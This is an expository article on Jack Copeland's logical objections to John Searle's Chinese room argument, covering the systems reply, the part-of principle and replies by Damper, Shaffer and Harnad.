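# Jack Copeland's critique of Searle's Chinese room and Chinese gym arguments

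## Searle's Chinese room argument

The Chinese room argument is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind by the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025), who taught at the University of California, Berkeley. Searle used it to argue that no computer could understand a language just by running the right program. He published the argument in 1980 in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, alongside more than two dozen commentaries, and was still defending it thirty years later.

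Jack Copeland, a philosopher at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, argues that Searle's conclusions do not follow from the premises, or follow only if one adds a false premise. This objection could be right even if no computer ever understands language. Copeland (1993) raised it against the Chinese room and two of Searle's later arguments about neural networks in the *Synthese* article *The curious case of the Chinese gym*. His book *Artificial Intelligence: A Philosophical Introduction* came out the same year. He restated the objection in a web essay in 2000 and in "The Chinese Room from a Logical Point of View", his chapter in Preston and Bishop's *Views into the Chinese Room* (2002).

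### Strong AI and the program SAM

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) distinguished two views of what artificial intelligence can do. According to weak AI, the computer is a tool for studying the mind that helps researchers state hypotheses precisely and test them. Searle did not object to this view. According to strong AI, running the right program is enough to give a computer a mind. Proponents of strong AI who say that a machine understands a story mean this literally, and they also think the program explains how people understand stories.

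The most important word here is "solely". Ten years later, Searle's *Scientific American* article *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* described strong AI as the view that anything that implements the right program, with the right inputs and outputs, must have thoughts and feelings, whether it is made of silicon, beer cans or toilet paper. Someone who says only that programmed computers might, for all we know, turn out to think does not support strong AI in this sense, and Searle's argument is not directed against that position.

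Searle's example in 1980 was the work of Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose program SAM (Script Applier Mechanism) answered questions about short stories. *What Makes SAM Run?*, a paper by Lehnert from the same group, described scripts as mundane knowledge of situations that recur with little variation, such as going to a restaurant, taking a bus or paying bills. People seldom notice that they are using this knowledge. Storytellers leave most of it out, and a program that stores it can fill the gaps. In Searle's illustration, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story never mentions eating, but any reader asked whether the man ate the hamburger will answer no, and a program with a restaurant script can do the same.

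Schank and Abelson (1975), in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, wrote that SAM could use scripts "to understand". Searle disputed that SAM literally understood, though he was careful not to attribute that claim to Schank. Copeland also thinks the word is inappropriate for SAM. However, Searle's argument does not depend on how SAM worked, and he meant it to cover every program that simulates human thinking, including any not yet written.

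### What happens in the room

Searle suggested that one way to test a theory of the mind is to ask what it would be like if one's own mind worked as the theory claims. He therefore imagined running a story program himself by hand. The man in the room is a native English speaker who knows no Chinese and is not even sure he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese.

He receives three batches of Chinese writing. The second and third come with rules in English for matching symbols in one batch with symbols in another and for choosing which symbols to hand back. The rules identify the symbols only by their shapes, which is all Searle means by "formal". Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a "script", the second a "story" and the third "questions". They call the symbols he returns "answers" and the English rules "the program". With practice he becomes so good at following the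 rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody reading his answers could tell them from a native speaker's.

The 1990 version is simpler. The man has baskets of symbols and a rule book, with rules such as "put this squiggle from the first basket next to that squoggle from the second". Somebody outside asks in Chinese what his favourite colour is. He follows the rules and hands back symbols that mean he likes blue best but is also fond of green, without knowing that anyone has mentioned colours.

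In Copeland's version, the man works more like an actual computer. He uses a table to convert the Chinese characters into binary code and back again. In between, he carries out with pencil and paper every operation on the code that a machine running the program would perform. Some writers, including the philosopher Kim Sterelny, have described the rule book as one giant table that pairs Chinese inputs with ready-made Chinese outputs. Copeland calls this a misunderstanding that is unfair to Searle. SAM did not work that way, and because nobody thinks a lookup table understands anything, the description makes Searle's conclusion seem obvious.

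Searle added a comparison in which the people outside also pass in stories and questions in English, and the man answers those as well. Judged from outside, his answers in the two languages are equally good. But he knows what the English words mean, while he knows the Chinese symbols only by their shapes. The contrast helps Searle answer critics who say that understanding is vague or comes in degrees. He agrees that it does, since he understood French less well than English, and German less well than French. But his argument needs only a clear case of not understanding, and he understood no Chinese at all.

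Searle argued that the man in the room does everything a computer does when it runs the program, but that this does not make him understand Chinese. He concluded that no computer understands Chinese solely by running the program.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* recasts Searle's argument as a refutation by counterexample. If strong AI is true, there is a program that makes any computing system running it understand Chinese. The man in the room could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. Therefore strong AI is false. The entry also notes that much depends on what is supposed to do the understanding. A 1978 paper from Schank's group attributed understanding to the computer in its title but to the program in its text. Copeland's first objection bears on this question, because it holds that the man is only one part of what runs the program.

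The other half of strong AI is the idea that such programs explain human understanding. Searle claimed only that nobody had given the slightest reason to believe this, not that the room proves it false.

### Valid arguments and question-begging ones

Copeland's critique concerns whether Searle's conclusions follow from his premises, so it relies on the logical notion of validity. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Suppose that every shop on a street closes on Sundays, and that the bakery is on that street. It follows that the bakery closes on Sundays. This argument is valid even if the first premise is false because the chemist is open until noon on Sundays, but it then gives no reason to believe its conclusion.

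The reverse argument is that the bakery closes on Sundays and is in the street, so every shop in the street closes on Sundays. This is invalid, because both premises could be true while a chemist in the street opens on Sundays. The conclusion of an invalid argument may still be true, as it would be here if the chemist and all the other shops also closed on Sundays.

An argument begs the question when it assumes what it is supposed to prove. For example, someone might tell a customer who doubts that a bakery closes on Sundays that it must, because it never opens on that day. The argument is valid, but it gives the customer no reason to accept its conclusion.

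### The axioms

By 1990 Searle had put his case into the form of a short derivation:

- Axiom 1: A computer program is formal, which is to say syntactic.
- Axiom 2: Human minds have contents, or semantics.
- Axiom 3: Syntax alone does not constitute semantics and is not enough to produce it.
- Conclusion 1: Programs do not constitute minds and are not enough to produce them.

Syntax here means the shapes of symbols and the rules for manipulating them, and semantics means what symbols or thoughts are about. A thought about the last election has the election as its content, whereas a string of zeros and ones can stand for whatever the programmer chooses.

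The argument can be reconstructed as a proof by contradiction. If running a program were enough for having a mind, it would be enough for having contents, since minds have them. But a program is only syntax, so syntax would then be enough for semantics, which contradicts the third axiom. (Strictly, the second axiom has to cover every mind, not just human ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* fixes this by dropping the word "human" from its restatement of the axiom.) Few people would dispute the first two axioms, so whether the argument succeeds depends almost entirely on the third.

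Searle supports the premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics in two ways that are hard to reconcile. He says that the Chinese room demonstrated it, but he also remarks that it is at one level true by definition, and later calls it a logical truth. If it is a logical truth, the room merely illustrates it and the argument does not need the man. Otherwise the room has to establish it, which requires a valid step from the man's ignorance to the absence of any understanding.

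The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, who replied to Searle in the same issue of *Scientific American*, accused him of begging the question. They imagined someone who shakes a magnet in a dark room, sees no glow, and concludes that light isn't electromagnetic. Light is electromagnetic anyway, and meaning may likewise be made of syntax, even if that seems unlikely from inside the room.

Searle answered that physics explains light causally, whereas symbols considered purely as symbols have no causal powers except to bring about the next step of the program. They also do not fix their own meaning. If the man grows bored, he may decide that the symbols are moves in a chess game, while a woman looking in through the window reads them as stock-market predictions, and nothing in the symbols determines which of them is right. The chess example is persuasive about marks on paper but less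 persuasive about a running computer, which is a physical process with effects of its own. For that case Searle relied on a dilemma: any understanding that arose from the physics of the machine would not support strong AI, which says that the physics does not matter.

### Brains as machines that think

A fourth axiom, "Brains cause minds", states Searle's positive view, which he later named biological naturalism. On this view, mental states are biological phenomena, like digestion, and are produced by particular processes in the brain. In his example, the peptide angiotensin II triggers certain neurons in the hypothalamus, and their firing causes at least some kinds of thirst. A computer could simulate this process down to the last synapse, but Searle saw no more reason to expect a simulation of thought to think than to expect a simulation of digestion to digest a pizza.

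Searle inferred from the fourth axiom that anything else capable of causing a mind must have causal powers at least equal to the brain's, which he acknowledged is trivial. An electric engine needs at least as much power as a petrol engine to drive a car as fast, but an engineer can't learn from this how to build one. The first conclusion doesn't depend on the fourth axiom, so a reader who rejects Searle's biological claim still has to address his case against strong AI.

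Searle argued that nothing could think solely by virtue of being a computer with the right program. He held that a machine could obviously think, since human beings are machines of that sort, and that a digital computer could too, since a brain has some level of description at which it runs programs. He allowed that Martians might think with brains made of different stuff, and in 1990 he wrote that, for all anyone knew, a thinking machine might be made of silicon chips or vacuum tubes. When he died in September 2025, Semafor's *‘Chinese room’ philosopher John Searle dies* (2025) summarized the thought experiment as an argument that AI could never be conscious, but neither his 1980 paper nor his 1990 one goes that far.

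### The systems reply

Searle tried the example on researchers in artificial intelligence before he published it. At Berkeley he heard the objection that he called the systems reply and came to regard as the most widely held. It grants that the man does not understand Chinese, but holds that he is only part of a larger system that does. The system also includes the program, the stock of Chinese symbols, the paper on which he keeps his workings, and the slots through which messages come and go. Searle once asked a defender of the reply whether he really meant that the room understands Chinese, and thought it daring when the defender said yes.

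One of Searle's answers to the systems reply was that it begs the question. The only reason to credit the system with understanding is that it uses a program to give the right Chinese answers to Chinese questions, and Searle designed the room to test whether that is enough for understanding. Copeland agrees with Searle about this, and says that his own objection does not commit him to claiming that the system understands.

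Searle's other answer was to change the story so that the man memorises the rules and symbols, does all the steps in his head and works outdoors. In this memorised version, the whole system is inside him. He still understands no Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system does not either, because it "is just a part of him". Copeland's second objection, that a part may do what the person cannot, applies to this last step.

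Some defenders of the reply anticipated this change and said that the man would then contain two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle replied that the two are not remotely alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He also argued that if inputs, outputs and a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too, since at some level of description it processes information.

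Searle's stomach example gives a good reason not to attribute a mind to everything that runs a program. It is a weaker reason for denying understanding to a subsystem that converses in fluent Chinese, which no stomach does. Searle anticipated this objection and answered that, from the man's point of view, there is no more information in the Chinese than in the food. But the man's point of view settles the matter only if nothing other than the man could understand the Chinese.

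## Copeland's first objection: the man is not the system

At the end of Searle's story, somebody asks the man whether his work has taught him any Chinese, and he says no. Copeland's first objection is that the man was the wrong party to ask, because his answer is only about himself. As Copeland tells it, the story has two main characters: the man, who does the labour, and the system, which produces the conversation and which Searle leaves mostly in the background. If the people outside asked the system in Chinese whether it understood them, it would say yes, since the program makes it answer as a native speaker would. That answer wouldn't prove that it understands, because the two sides disagree about whether such answers are a sign of real understanding.

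### From the man to the system

Copeland writes out the argument as one step:

- Premise: However much the man manipulates symbols, this does not enable him to understand the Chinese he is given.
- Conclusion: However much the man manipulates symbols, this does not enable the system to understand the Chinese it is given.

Both sentences describe the same activity, and only the subject of "understand" changes, so the step is easy to miss. Copeland shows that the step is invalid by giving an argument of the same form on a different subject. If a company's cleaner has never sold pyjamas to Korea, it does not follow that the company never has, since it may have a busy export department. In his 2002 chapter, where the man is called Clerk, Copeland instead points out that Clerk has no taxable assets in Japan, but the organisation he belongs to may have plenty. Copeland calls this objection the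 logical reply.

Separating the man from the system is fair to Searle, because the man does only the job of a computer's processor. In 1990 Searle labelled the man "the computer", the rule book "the program" and the baskets of symbols "the data base", which makes the man correspond to the whole machine. But a real digital computer holds its program and data in its own memory. Without them, only a processor remains, which fetches an instruction, carries it out and fetches the next, as the man does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Georges Rey also compared the man to a processor.

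### Why Copeland distinguishes it from the systems reply

Defenders of the systems reply say that the system understands Chinese. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, held that a system with the apparent capacity to understand Chinese would have to understand it. Searle can fairly answer that this assumes what is in dispute. Copeland doesn't claim that the system understands Chinese. He describes his logical reply as "a point about entailment", which holds whether or not the room can understand anything.

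Copeland thinks that SAM does not understand stories, so he accepts Searle's conclusion about a room that runs SAM, but he rejects Searle's argument for it. Similarly, the cleaner's company may never have sold anything abroad, but the fact that the cleaner hasn't would be a poor reason to think so.

In the *Synthese* article, Copeland does not say whether a symbol processor of some other kind could think. He says the Chinese room argument has nothing useful to add to that discussion, and refers readers to two chapters of his book *Artificial Intelligence* (1993) for his own views. In the book, he analyses what researchers would have to achieve before they could claim to have built a thinking machine, and assesses their chances. This suggests that he does not think logic rules out such a machine.

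The Stanford Encyclopedia nevertheless lists Copeland among those who pressed the systems reply. Whether he belongs there depends on how one states the reply. The entry groups the systems reply with critics who object to the inference from the man's ignorance and say that something else might understand, which describes Copeland well. But it defines the reply itself as the claim that the system as a whole does understand, which Copeland has not said.

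The computer scientist Robert Damper argues for merging the logical reply with the systems reply. In *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but not yet Buried* (2004), he says that if the systems reply means only that intelligence could reside in the whole system, it already includes the logical reply. He thinks Copeland can separate them only by reading the systems reply too narrowly.

"Could" has two meanings here. It may mean that a system of this kind is really capable of understanding, a claim about programs and machines that Copeland does not make in general and denies in the case of SAM. Or it may mean only that the man's ignorance does not rule out the system's understanding. This second claim is the logical reply, but anyone who makes only this claim has given up the statement that Searle accused of begging the question. So Damper is right that the two replies overlap, but the difference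 still matters, because a defender of the systems reply has to give Searle some evidence that the system understands and Copeland does not.

### Must the tax example resemble the room?

Damper also objects to the tax example. He says that company law creates organisations that can hold taxable assets so that they can act in place of an individual, and that the Chinese room is nothing like that.

But a counterexample to a form of argument needs only the same form, a true premise and a false conclusion, so it does not have to resemble the original case in other ways. Damper's remark about company law explains how an organisation can own things that its clerk does not, but it does not make the inference valid.

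Copeland's examples show that Searle needs a further premise to get from the man to the system, but they do not prove him wrong. Someone who tastes a spoonful of well-stirred coffee and finds it unsweetened can infer that the rest of the cup is unsweetened too, because stirring spreads sugar evenly. But someone who finds that the spoonful weighs less than twenty grams cannot infer that the whole cup does. Searle might say that understanding is like sweetness in this respect, and that no system can have it unless the person operating it does. He would then have to defend that premise.

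A better version of Damper's complaint is that the cleaner has nothing to do with selling pyjamas, whereas the man in the room carries out every step of the program. Perhaps whoever does all the work must also have any understanding that the work produces. But a limited company can have a single employee who is also its only director. She signs every contract and makes every payment, and the company can still owe a debt that she does not owe. Understanding may behave differently from debt, but Searle would again have to argue for that.

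### Which system runs the program?

A defender of Searle can reply that Copeland has attacked an argument Searle never gave. In the abstract of his 1980 paper, Searle wrote that his argument works by showing how a human agent could run the program and still lack the relevant intentionality, the property mental states have of being about something. He repeated the point in his response to the commentators, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, arguing that intentionality cannot consist in running a program because an agent could run it without having the right kind of intentionality.

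Searle is offering a counterexample to a general claim, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia's reconstruction of his argument. The first premise is that, if strong AI is true, any computing system that runs the right program, C, comes to understand Chinese. The second is that the man could run C without coming to understand Chinese. It follows validly that strong AI is false, and the argument makes no inference from a part to a whole.

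In this reconstruction, a computing system is anything, human or not, that can run a program. If the man runs C, he is a computing system that runs C without understanding Chinese. Whether the room as a whole understands Chinese doesn't matter, because strong AI was supposed to hold for every computing system.

Copeland's distinction therefore now affects the truth of the second premise rather than the validity of the argument. If the man alone runs C, Searle's argument succeeds. If the man runs C only together with the rule book, the symbols and the paper, then strong AI implies that this larger system understands Chinese, and the man's ignorance is not a counterexample.

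Ordinary language gives Searle some support. When a child multiplies two long numbers on paper, we say that the child did the multiplication, and we give the paper no credit. An older example is less favourable to him. In 1948 Alan Turing described a "paper machine" for playing chess, in which a person follows written instructions and produces strings such as "N–QB7". The operator need not know how to play chess, or even that the strings are chess moves. Suppose someone argued that no program is enough for playing chess, because the operator could run any such program and still be unable to play. Most people would reject this conclusion, since computers play chess by running programs, and would say that the operator is not the chess player. Searle could answer that computers only simulate chess, but then he would be relying on his view of what computers do, not supporting it with the example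 of the operator.

A supporter of AI can also reword the first premise to say that running the program creates understanding, whoever or whatever has it, instead of saying that the system running the program understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this the virtual mind reply and reports an argument for it by the philosopher David Cole. Suppose the people outside ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers will not give the man's height or describe his breakfast. If anyone understands the questions, Cole argues, it is somebody other than the man. To refute this version of strong AI, Searle would have to show that nothing understands Chinese when the program runs. The man's report about himself cannot show that, so Searle again needs the step Copeland objected to.

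### Is the whole room only syntax?

Searle's best answer to Copeland applies to the whole system directly, without relying on the man. In 1990 he wrote that shuffling symbols gives no access to their meanings, and that this is "as much true of the whole room" as of the person inside it. The room contains the rules and more symbols than the man does, but on Searle's view it still has only syntax. If his third axiom is right and syntax is never sufficient for semantics, the system cannot understand Chinese any more than the man can.

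This argument is valid, and Copeland's example of the cleaner is irrelevant to it. But the man's ignorance can no longer serve as evidence for the third axiom, which needs other support.

Searle gave the example of a bored man who decides that the Chinese symbols are chess moves, and said that there is no limit to the number of interpretations the symbols could bear. But reinterpreting a long text is much harder than it sounds. Anyone can decide that one symbol means "bishop", but that meaning also has to make sense in every other sentence where the symbol appears. It would be very hard to turn a page of dialogue from a Chinese novel into a stock-market forecast just by giving the symbols new meanings. Codebreakers rely on this constraint, since a wrong guess about a cipher soon produces nonsense and a long enough message usually has only one sensible solution.

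So the structure of a text limits what it can mean much more than Searle suggested. But this does not show that a system that handles the text knows what it means. An ancient inscription may have only one possible reading, yet the stone it is carved on does not understand it. The objection weakens Searle's support for the third axiom but does not show that the axiom is false.

The Churchlands objected that Searle was not entitled to assume his third axiom. In *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), they agreed with him that the room does not understand Chinese, so they too were criticising his argument and not its verdict on the room. They pointed out that the axiom is almost the same statement as the conclusion that programs are not sufficient for minds. Classical AI research rests on the hypothesis that the right manipulation of symbols, properly connected to inputs and outputs, can produce the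 mental states that people have, and the axiom assumes that this hypothesis is false.

Their luminous room example, about a man with a magnet in a dark room, is meant to show that the thought experiment cannot support the axiom either. They set it shortly after 1864, when James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A critic argues that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces by themselves are not sufficient for luminance. The critic concludes that electricity and magnetism are not sufficient for light. To support the third premise, the critic points out that the room stays dark even though, by Maxwell's theory, the man is making electromagnetic waves.

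Maxwell could say that the man moves the magnet too slowly, by a factor of about 10<sup>15</sup>. The critic would reply that speed is irrelevant, since the room already contains everything the theory requires for light. Maxwell could insist that the room is full of light, but that its wavelength is too long and its intensity too weak for human eyes. He would be right, but people in the 1860s would have laughed at him. Searle likewise says that the slowness of the man in the Chinese room is irrelevant, and he relies on readers finding it obvious that the room contains no understanding.

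The comparison shows that such a sense of the obvious is weak evidence, but it does less to support the claim that syntax produces meaning. Maxwell's equations predicted a speed for electromagnetic waves that matched the measured speed of light, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of how symbol manipulation becomes understanding. The Churchlands accepted that the third axiom might be true and denied only that Searle was in a position to know it. They also thought that classical AI was likely to fail, because its results were poor and brains work so differently.

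Damper reports a different argument that the philosopher John Haugeland made in the 2002 volume. Haugeland said that no serious AI researcher believes syntax alone is enough for semantics. He argued that a program has to be something a physical machine can carry out, so a theory about programs is already a theory about causes. If Haugeland is right, Searle's axiom could be true without damaging the research Searle was criticising. Searle would answer that a theory which depends on particular physical causes is not what he meant by strong AI.

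### Shaffer's missing premise

In *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room* (2009), the philosopher Michael Shaffer finds a gap in Searle's argument close to the one that Copeland found. He knew of only one earlier treatment of the argument's logic that was both specific and detailed, Copeland's of 1993. The story shows at most that the man lacks the mental states of a native Chinese speaker. To conclude that syntax is not sufficient for mental content, Searle needs another premise, which Shaffer calls SM: if the man lacks those mental states, syntax is not sufficient for mental content.

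Shaffer thinks that the usual replies beg the question, whether they say that the room understands Chinese or that the man does. He denies SM without saying either. He imagines a world like ours except for one additional law of nature, by which meaning emerges from any sufficiently rich system of syntax, much as liquidity emerges in ordinary matter. Such a law is not contradictory, and nothing in Searle's story excludes it. Shaffer concludes that a defender of AI need only say that syntax could be sufficient for semantics.

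Nute (2011), in *A Logical Hole the Chinese Room Avoids*, replied that Shaffer had misinterpreted the modal scope of a major premise (what its claim about possibility covers) and that Searle does not make the mistake.

Shaffer's use of possibility is suspect. According to strong AI, the right program guarantees a mind in anything that runs it. To refute this, Searle needs only one possible case in which the program runs and there is no understanding. Shaffer describes a different possible case, in which understanding does occur. Both cases can be possible, just as a struck match may light in a dry room and fail to light in a damp one. Moreover, the understanding in Shaffer's world depends partly on the extra law, so the program alone does not produce it.

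Shaffer's world therefore does not save strong AI. But Copeland gives a simpler reason to doubt SM, one that requires no new laws of nature. If the system might understand Chinese when the man does not, then the man's lack of understanding does not show that syntax is insufficient.

### Did Searle answer Copeland?

Searle could have answered Copeland in 2002, when both wrote chapters for Preston and Bishop's volume, but he did not. In the 2008 reprint of his chapter, *Twenty-one years in the Chinese Room*, Searle says that he will not spend much time on the many detailed arguments against him, and that he has already answered more criticisms of the Chinese room than of all his other controversial theses put together. Anthony Freeman observed in his review of the volume, *Output* (Times Higher Education, 2003), that Searle did not respond directly to any of the other contributors. Searle's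 references do not include Copeland's work, and he seems never to have answered Copeland by name.

In the chapter, Searle restated his main claim, that the formal processes of a program cannot by themselves guarantee mental content. He wrote that the argument rests on two "logical truths", that syntax is not semantics and that simulation is not duplication. The second matters more for his arguments about neural networks. Damper suspected that Searle might be changing the argument rather than only clarifying it. Stevan Harnad, who edited the journal that published the 1980 paper and largely defends Searle, also thought that the argument had sometimes shifted.

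The new wording is certainly weaker, because the fact that syntax is not semantics does not imply that syntax is insufficient for semantics. Being square is a different property from having four sides, but it is sufficient for having four sides. Searle needs the claim that syntax is insufficient, and it is far from clear that this is a truth of logic. Rapaport, a computer scientist who reviewed the volume, argued that one can deny it without contradiction. A program could take in signals from objects in the world and store internal stand-ins for them. Its symbols could then get their meaning from their relations to these stand-ins, and those relations would themselves be a matter of symbol manipulation. Searle would presumably reply that the stand-ins are just more symbols that nobody in the room understands. He may be right, but that is a substantive claim about meaning and needs an argument.

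Searle did have one argument that infers the system's ignorance from the man's without assuming the third axiom. In this version of the story, the man memorises the whole system, so nothing in it is outside him.

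## Copeland's second objection: a part may do what the person cannot

Searle answered the systems reply by supposing that the man memorises the whole system, so that all of it is inside him. Copeland needs a new objection to this version, because the example of the cleaner and the company concerned an inference from a part to a whole, whereas Searle now argues from the whole man to a part of him.

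### The repaired argument

Copeland finds two further premises in Searle's reply and adds them to the original argument:

- Premise: However much the man manipulates symbols, this does not enable him to understand Chinese.
- Added premise: The system is part of the man.
- Added premise: If the man cannot understand Chinese, no part of him can.
- Conclusion: However much the man manipulates symbols, this does not enable the system to understand Chinese.

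Copeland agrees that this argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject one of its premises. If the system understood Chinese, a part of the man would understand it, because the system is part of him. But no part of him can understand Chinese unless he can, so he would understand it too, which contradicts the original premise that he doesn't.

Copeland rejects the premise that no part of the man can understand Chinese if he cannot. Searle gave no argument for it, and Copeland treats it as one case of a general rule, the part-of principle, under which no part of a person can do what the person cannot. This rule is easy to refute, since a man's hand can fit through a letterbox even though the man cannot. Searle could dismiss this example because fitting through a letterbox is not a mental ability, so Copeland chose a task that normally takes intelligence.

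### The kidnapped man

In Copeland's story, a group of fanatical AI researchers believe the way to achieve superhuman intelligence is to run "neuronic programs" on human brain tissue. They cannot get official backing, so they kidnap a man and strap him to a surgical couch in a cellar beneath their laboratory. Wires connect his shaven skull to a keyboard and screen. The researchers imprint a program on a small area of his cortex without removing or damaging any tissue, and the cortex has so much spare capacity that he keeps all his faculties.

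The program proves theorems of tense logic, the branch of logic that deals with past and future. (For example, if something is true now, it will always be the case that it was once true.) The researchers type in formulas and the patch of cortex proves them. The man watches the input and output on the screen, but the symbols mean nothing to him. A part of him can therefore prove theorems that he cannot.

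Copeland changed the program's task from one text to another. In the preprint of the *Synthese* article, the program proves theorems of tense logic. In the 1993 book, according to Damper, it solves tensor equations, which are common in physics. In the 2002 chapter, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Copeland's example is that parts of our brains solve tensor equations that enable us to catch cricket balls.

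The cricket example doesn't depend on an imagined kidnapping, because most people who can catch a ball could not solve a tensor equation. But whether the brain literally solves equations is debatable. A planet's motion follows Newton's equations, and nobody thinks that the planet solves them. The tense-logic example avoids this difficulty, because a proof is a series of formulas that anyone with the training can check.

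Searle could say that the patch of cortex only manipulates symbols and doesn't really prove anything. If proving a theorem means producing a correct proof, the patch can do it and the man cannot, so the part-of principle is false. If it means understanding why the theorem is true, Searle will deny that the patch can do it, as he would for any program. Copeland's example refutes the general principle but leaves Searle free to defend a narrower one about understanding.

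### Can the man be wrong about himself?

Searle could also try to save the part-of principle by saying that the kidnapped man can prove the theorems, since a part of him can. The man would deny this, and Searle would have to dismiss his denial. But then, Copeland argues, Searle must also dismiss the denial of the man who has memorised the Chinese program, and that man may understand Chinese without knowing it. If Searle instead accepts both denials, he has to give up the principle.

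Copeland calls the assumption that the man's word is decisive Searle's "Incorrigibility Thesis" and complains that Searle never supported it. Searle was more moderate in his 1980 response to the commentators, where he called it "a plain fact" that he did not understand Chinese but accepted that evidence could overturn this, as with any empirical fact. He might discover that he was a competent Mandarin speaker, though someone would at least have to show that he unconsciously knew what many Chinese expressions meant.

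This moderate view does not solve Searle's problem. If he said that the proofs on the screen outweigh the kidnapped man's denial, he would have to explain why the memoriser's fluent Chinese, which is evidence of the same kind, does not outweigh the memoriser's denial.

People sometimes do not know what their own brains can do. Braswell, in *Copeland on Searle*, gives the example of blindsight, in which damage to the primary visual cortex leaves people unaware of objects in front of them. Researchers asked one patient to walk down a hallway with obstacles such as bins and filing cabinets. He steered around them without being aware of them, and could not explain why he had not walked straight ahead. Braswell concludes that the patient's visual system understood that the obstacles were there, although the patient did not.

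The case is good evidence that people can fail to report some of their abilities. It is a weaker counterexample to the part-of principle, because the patient himself avoided the obstacles, and steering around a bin is very different from understanding a language.

### Is understanding an exception?

Copeland doubts that Searle could defend the principle even for understanding alone. He thinks it fails for any ability if some subsystem of a person has that ability and sends its output directly to the outside world. If the kidnappers got the man's liver to emulate a brain while it stayed in his body, with its own channels for input and output, there would be counterexamples involving every form of thought.

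Searle might object that a liver running a simulation of a brain would understand nothing, but the example doesn't have to involve a program. Searle accepted that anything with the relevant causal powers of the brain could think. If the researchers gave the liver those powers, on Searle's own theory it could understand Chinese while the man did not. Searle could reply that such a liver would be a second thinker in the man's body and no longer part of him. But a supporter of AI could say the same of the memorised system, and then Searle could not assume that the system is part of the man.

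Copeland also quotes Searle against the idea that only whole people understand. Daniel Dennett had written in 1980 that he understood English but his brain didn't. Searle answered that he saw nothing odd in saying that his own brain understands English. Dennett, he said, might as well claim that he digests pizza but his stomach doesn't. In a 1982 exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books, Dennett pointed out that much depends on the verb, since a stomach may digest pizza but it would be foolish to look for the part of a person that enjoys it.

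If understanding is like enjoyment in this respect, no part of a person ever understands anything, and the narrower principle is true. Searle cannot defend the principle that way, because he said that his brain understands English. His remark helps Copeland only a little, because Searle understands English too, and Copeland needs a part that could understand something the person does not.

### Searle's case against a Chinese-speaking part

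Searle did argue that no part of the man understands Chinese. He said that the supposed Chinese subsystem knows only which squiggle follows which, and that it is merely part of the English subsystem, since the man follows rules in English. The memoriser does differ from the kidnapped man, who does nothing while the program runs in his cortex. The memoriser consciously carries out every step, so one might expect him to notice any understanding that resulted.

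The computer scientist Robert Wilensky had already rejected this expectation in a commentary published with Searle's 1980 paper. He pointed out that most interesting systems run on systems with weaker abilities. For example, a computer's hardware may be unable to sort a list, while a program running on it can. The man knows about the squiggles because he manipulates them, but a system that understood Chinese as a result of his work would be no more aware of them than we are of the processes underlying our own thoughts. Searle replied that there is no understanding as long as the symbols have no meaning attached to them. This reply repeats his claim about syntax and semantics, which does not depend on what the man notices.

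In the 1982 letters, Searle denied that he had argued from the parts of a system to the whole. He said his point was that neither the man nor the system has any way of attaching meaning to the symbols. But he then quoted a passage of his own that repeats the memorised version, which still needs the premise that Copeland rejects.

The Stanford Encyclopedia compares Searle's reasoning with a later idea of the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. They described a man called Otto who makes up for his failing memory by writing things in notebooks. If Otto can regain an ability by moving information out of his head, perhaps Searle's man can gain all the system's abilities by moving the rule book into his. But Otto can read his notes, whereas Searle's man doesn't know what the Chinese symbols mean.

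Harnad, by contrast, considers the memorised version decisive. In *Minds, Machines and Searle 2* (2001), he notes that we normally cannot check whether another being has a mind. But if mental states are just computational states, everything that runs the right program has the same ones, so a person could run the program himself and see whether he has them. Harnad calls this "Searle's Periscope". It works only if any understanding the program produced would belong to the person running it, which Copeland questions.

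Harnad regards talk of a second understander inside the man as ad hoc "heroics", and says such speculations could save even creationism. He concedes that they show Searle's argument is not a proof, but still thinks it gives the only plausible prediction based on what we know. This grants most of Copeland's point, since Copeland claims only that Searle has not ruled out a second understander.

Harnad also says that the argument depends entirely on understanding being a conscious state, which Searle did not explicitly admit. People sometimes find that their fingers can dial a phone number they cannot recall. But someone who spent a lifetime exchanging letters with a pen pal in a language he could not read would be more like a sleepwalker than a person who understood the language. If Harnad is right, the unconscious processes that help us catch a ball are a poor model for understanding Chinese,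 and any part of the man that understood Chinese would have to be conscious. The man could not tell us whether it was, because he would not share its consciousness, but a separate consciousness within him is a much stranger possibility than the cricket example suggests.

Damper agrees with Harnad about the heroics and calls the kidnapping "wildly imaginative and totally implausible". But a counterexample to a general principle only has to be possible, and the memorised version is just as far-fetched. Damper thinks that memorising and running such a program is so far beyond human ability that nobody knows what it would be like. He remembers learning his multiplication tables by rote and feeling more and more, as he used them, that he understood multiplication. He admits that a child with a teacher is in a different position from a man who does not know he is answering questions, but he doubts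 it is obvious that the memoriser would understand no Chinese.

### Two persons in one head

Some philosophers go further than Copeland. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, David Cole and Ned Block both argue that a man who memorised the program would not become the system. The result would be more like multiple personality, with one person in his head who knows only English and another who knows only Chinese. Cole adds that a single program might answer questions in both Chinese and Korean, expressing different memories and beliefs in each language and giving answers in each that deny any knowledge of the other. He concludes that these would be two minds, neither of which could be the man running the program.

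In a passage from the 2002 chapter that Causey quotes in *A Critique of Pure Computation*, Copeland writes that it is "all too conceivable" that a homunculus (a little man) or "homuncular system" in the man's head could understand Chinese when the man could not. He doesn't say that there is one, and it would not have to be a person, so he does not need to say how many persons there would be.

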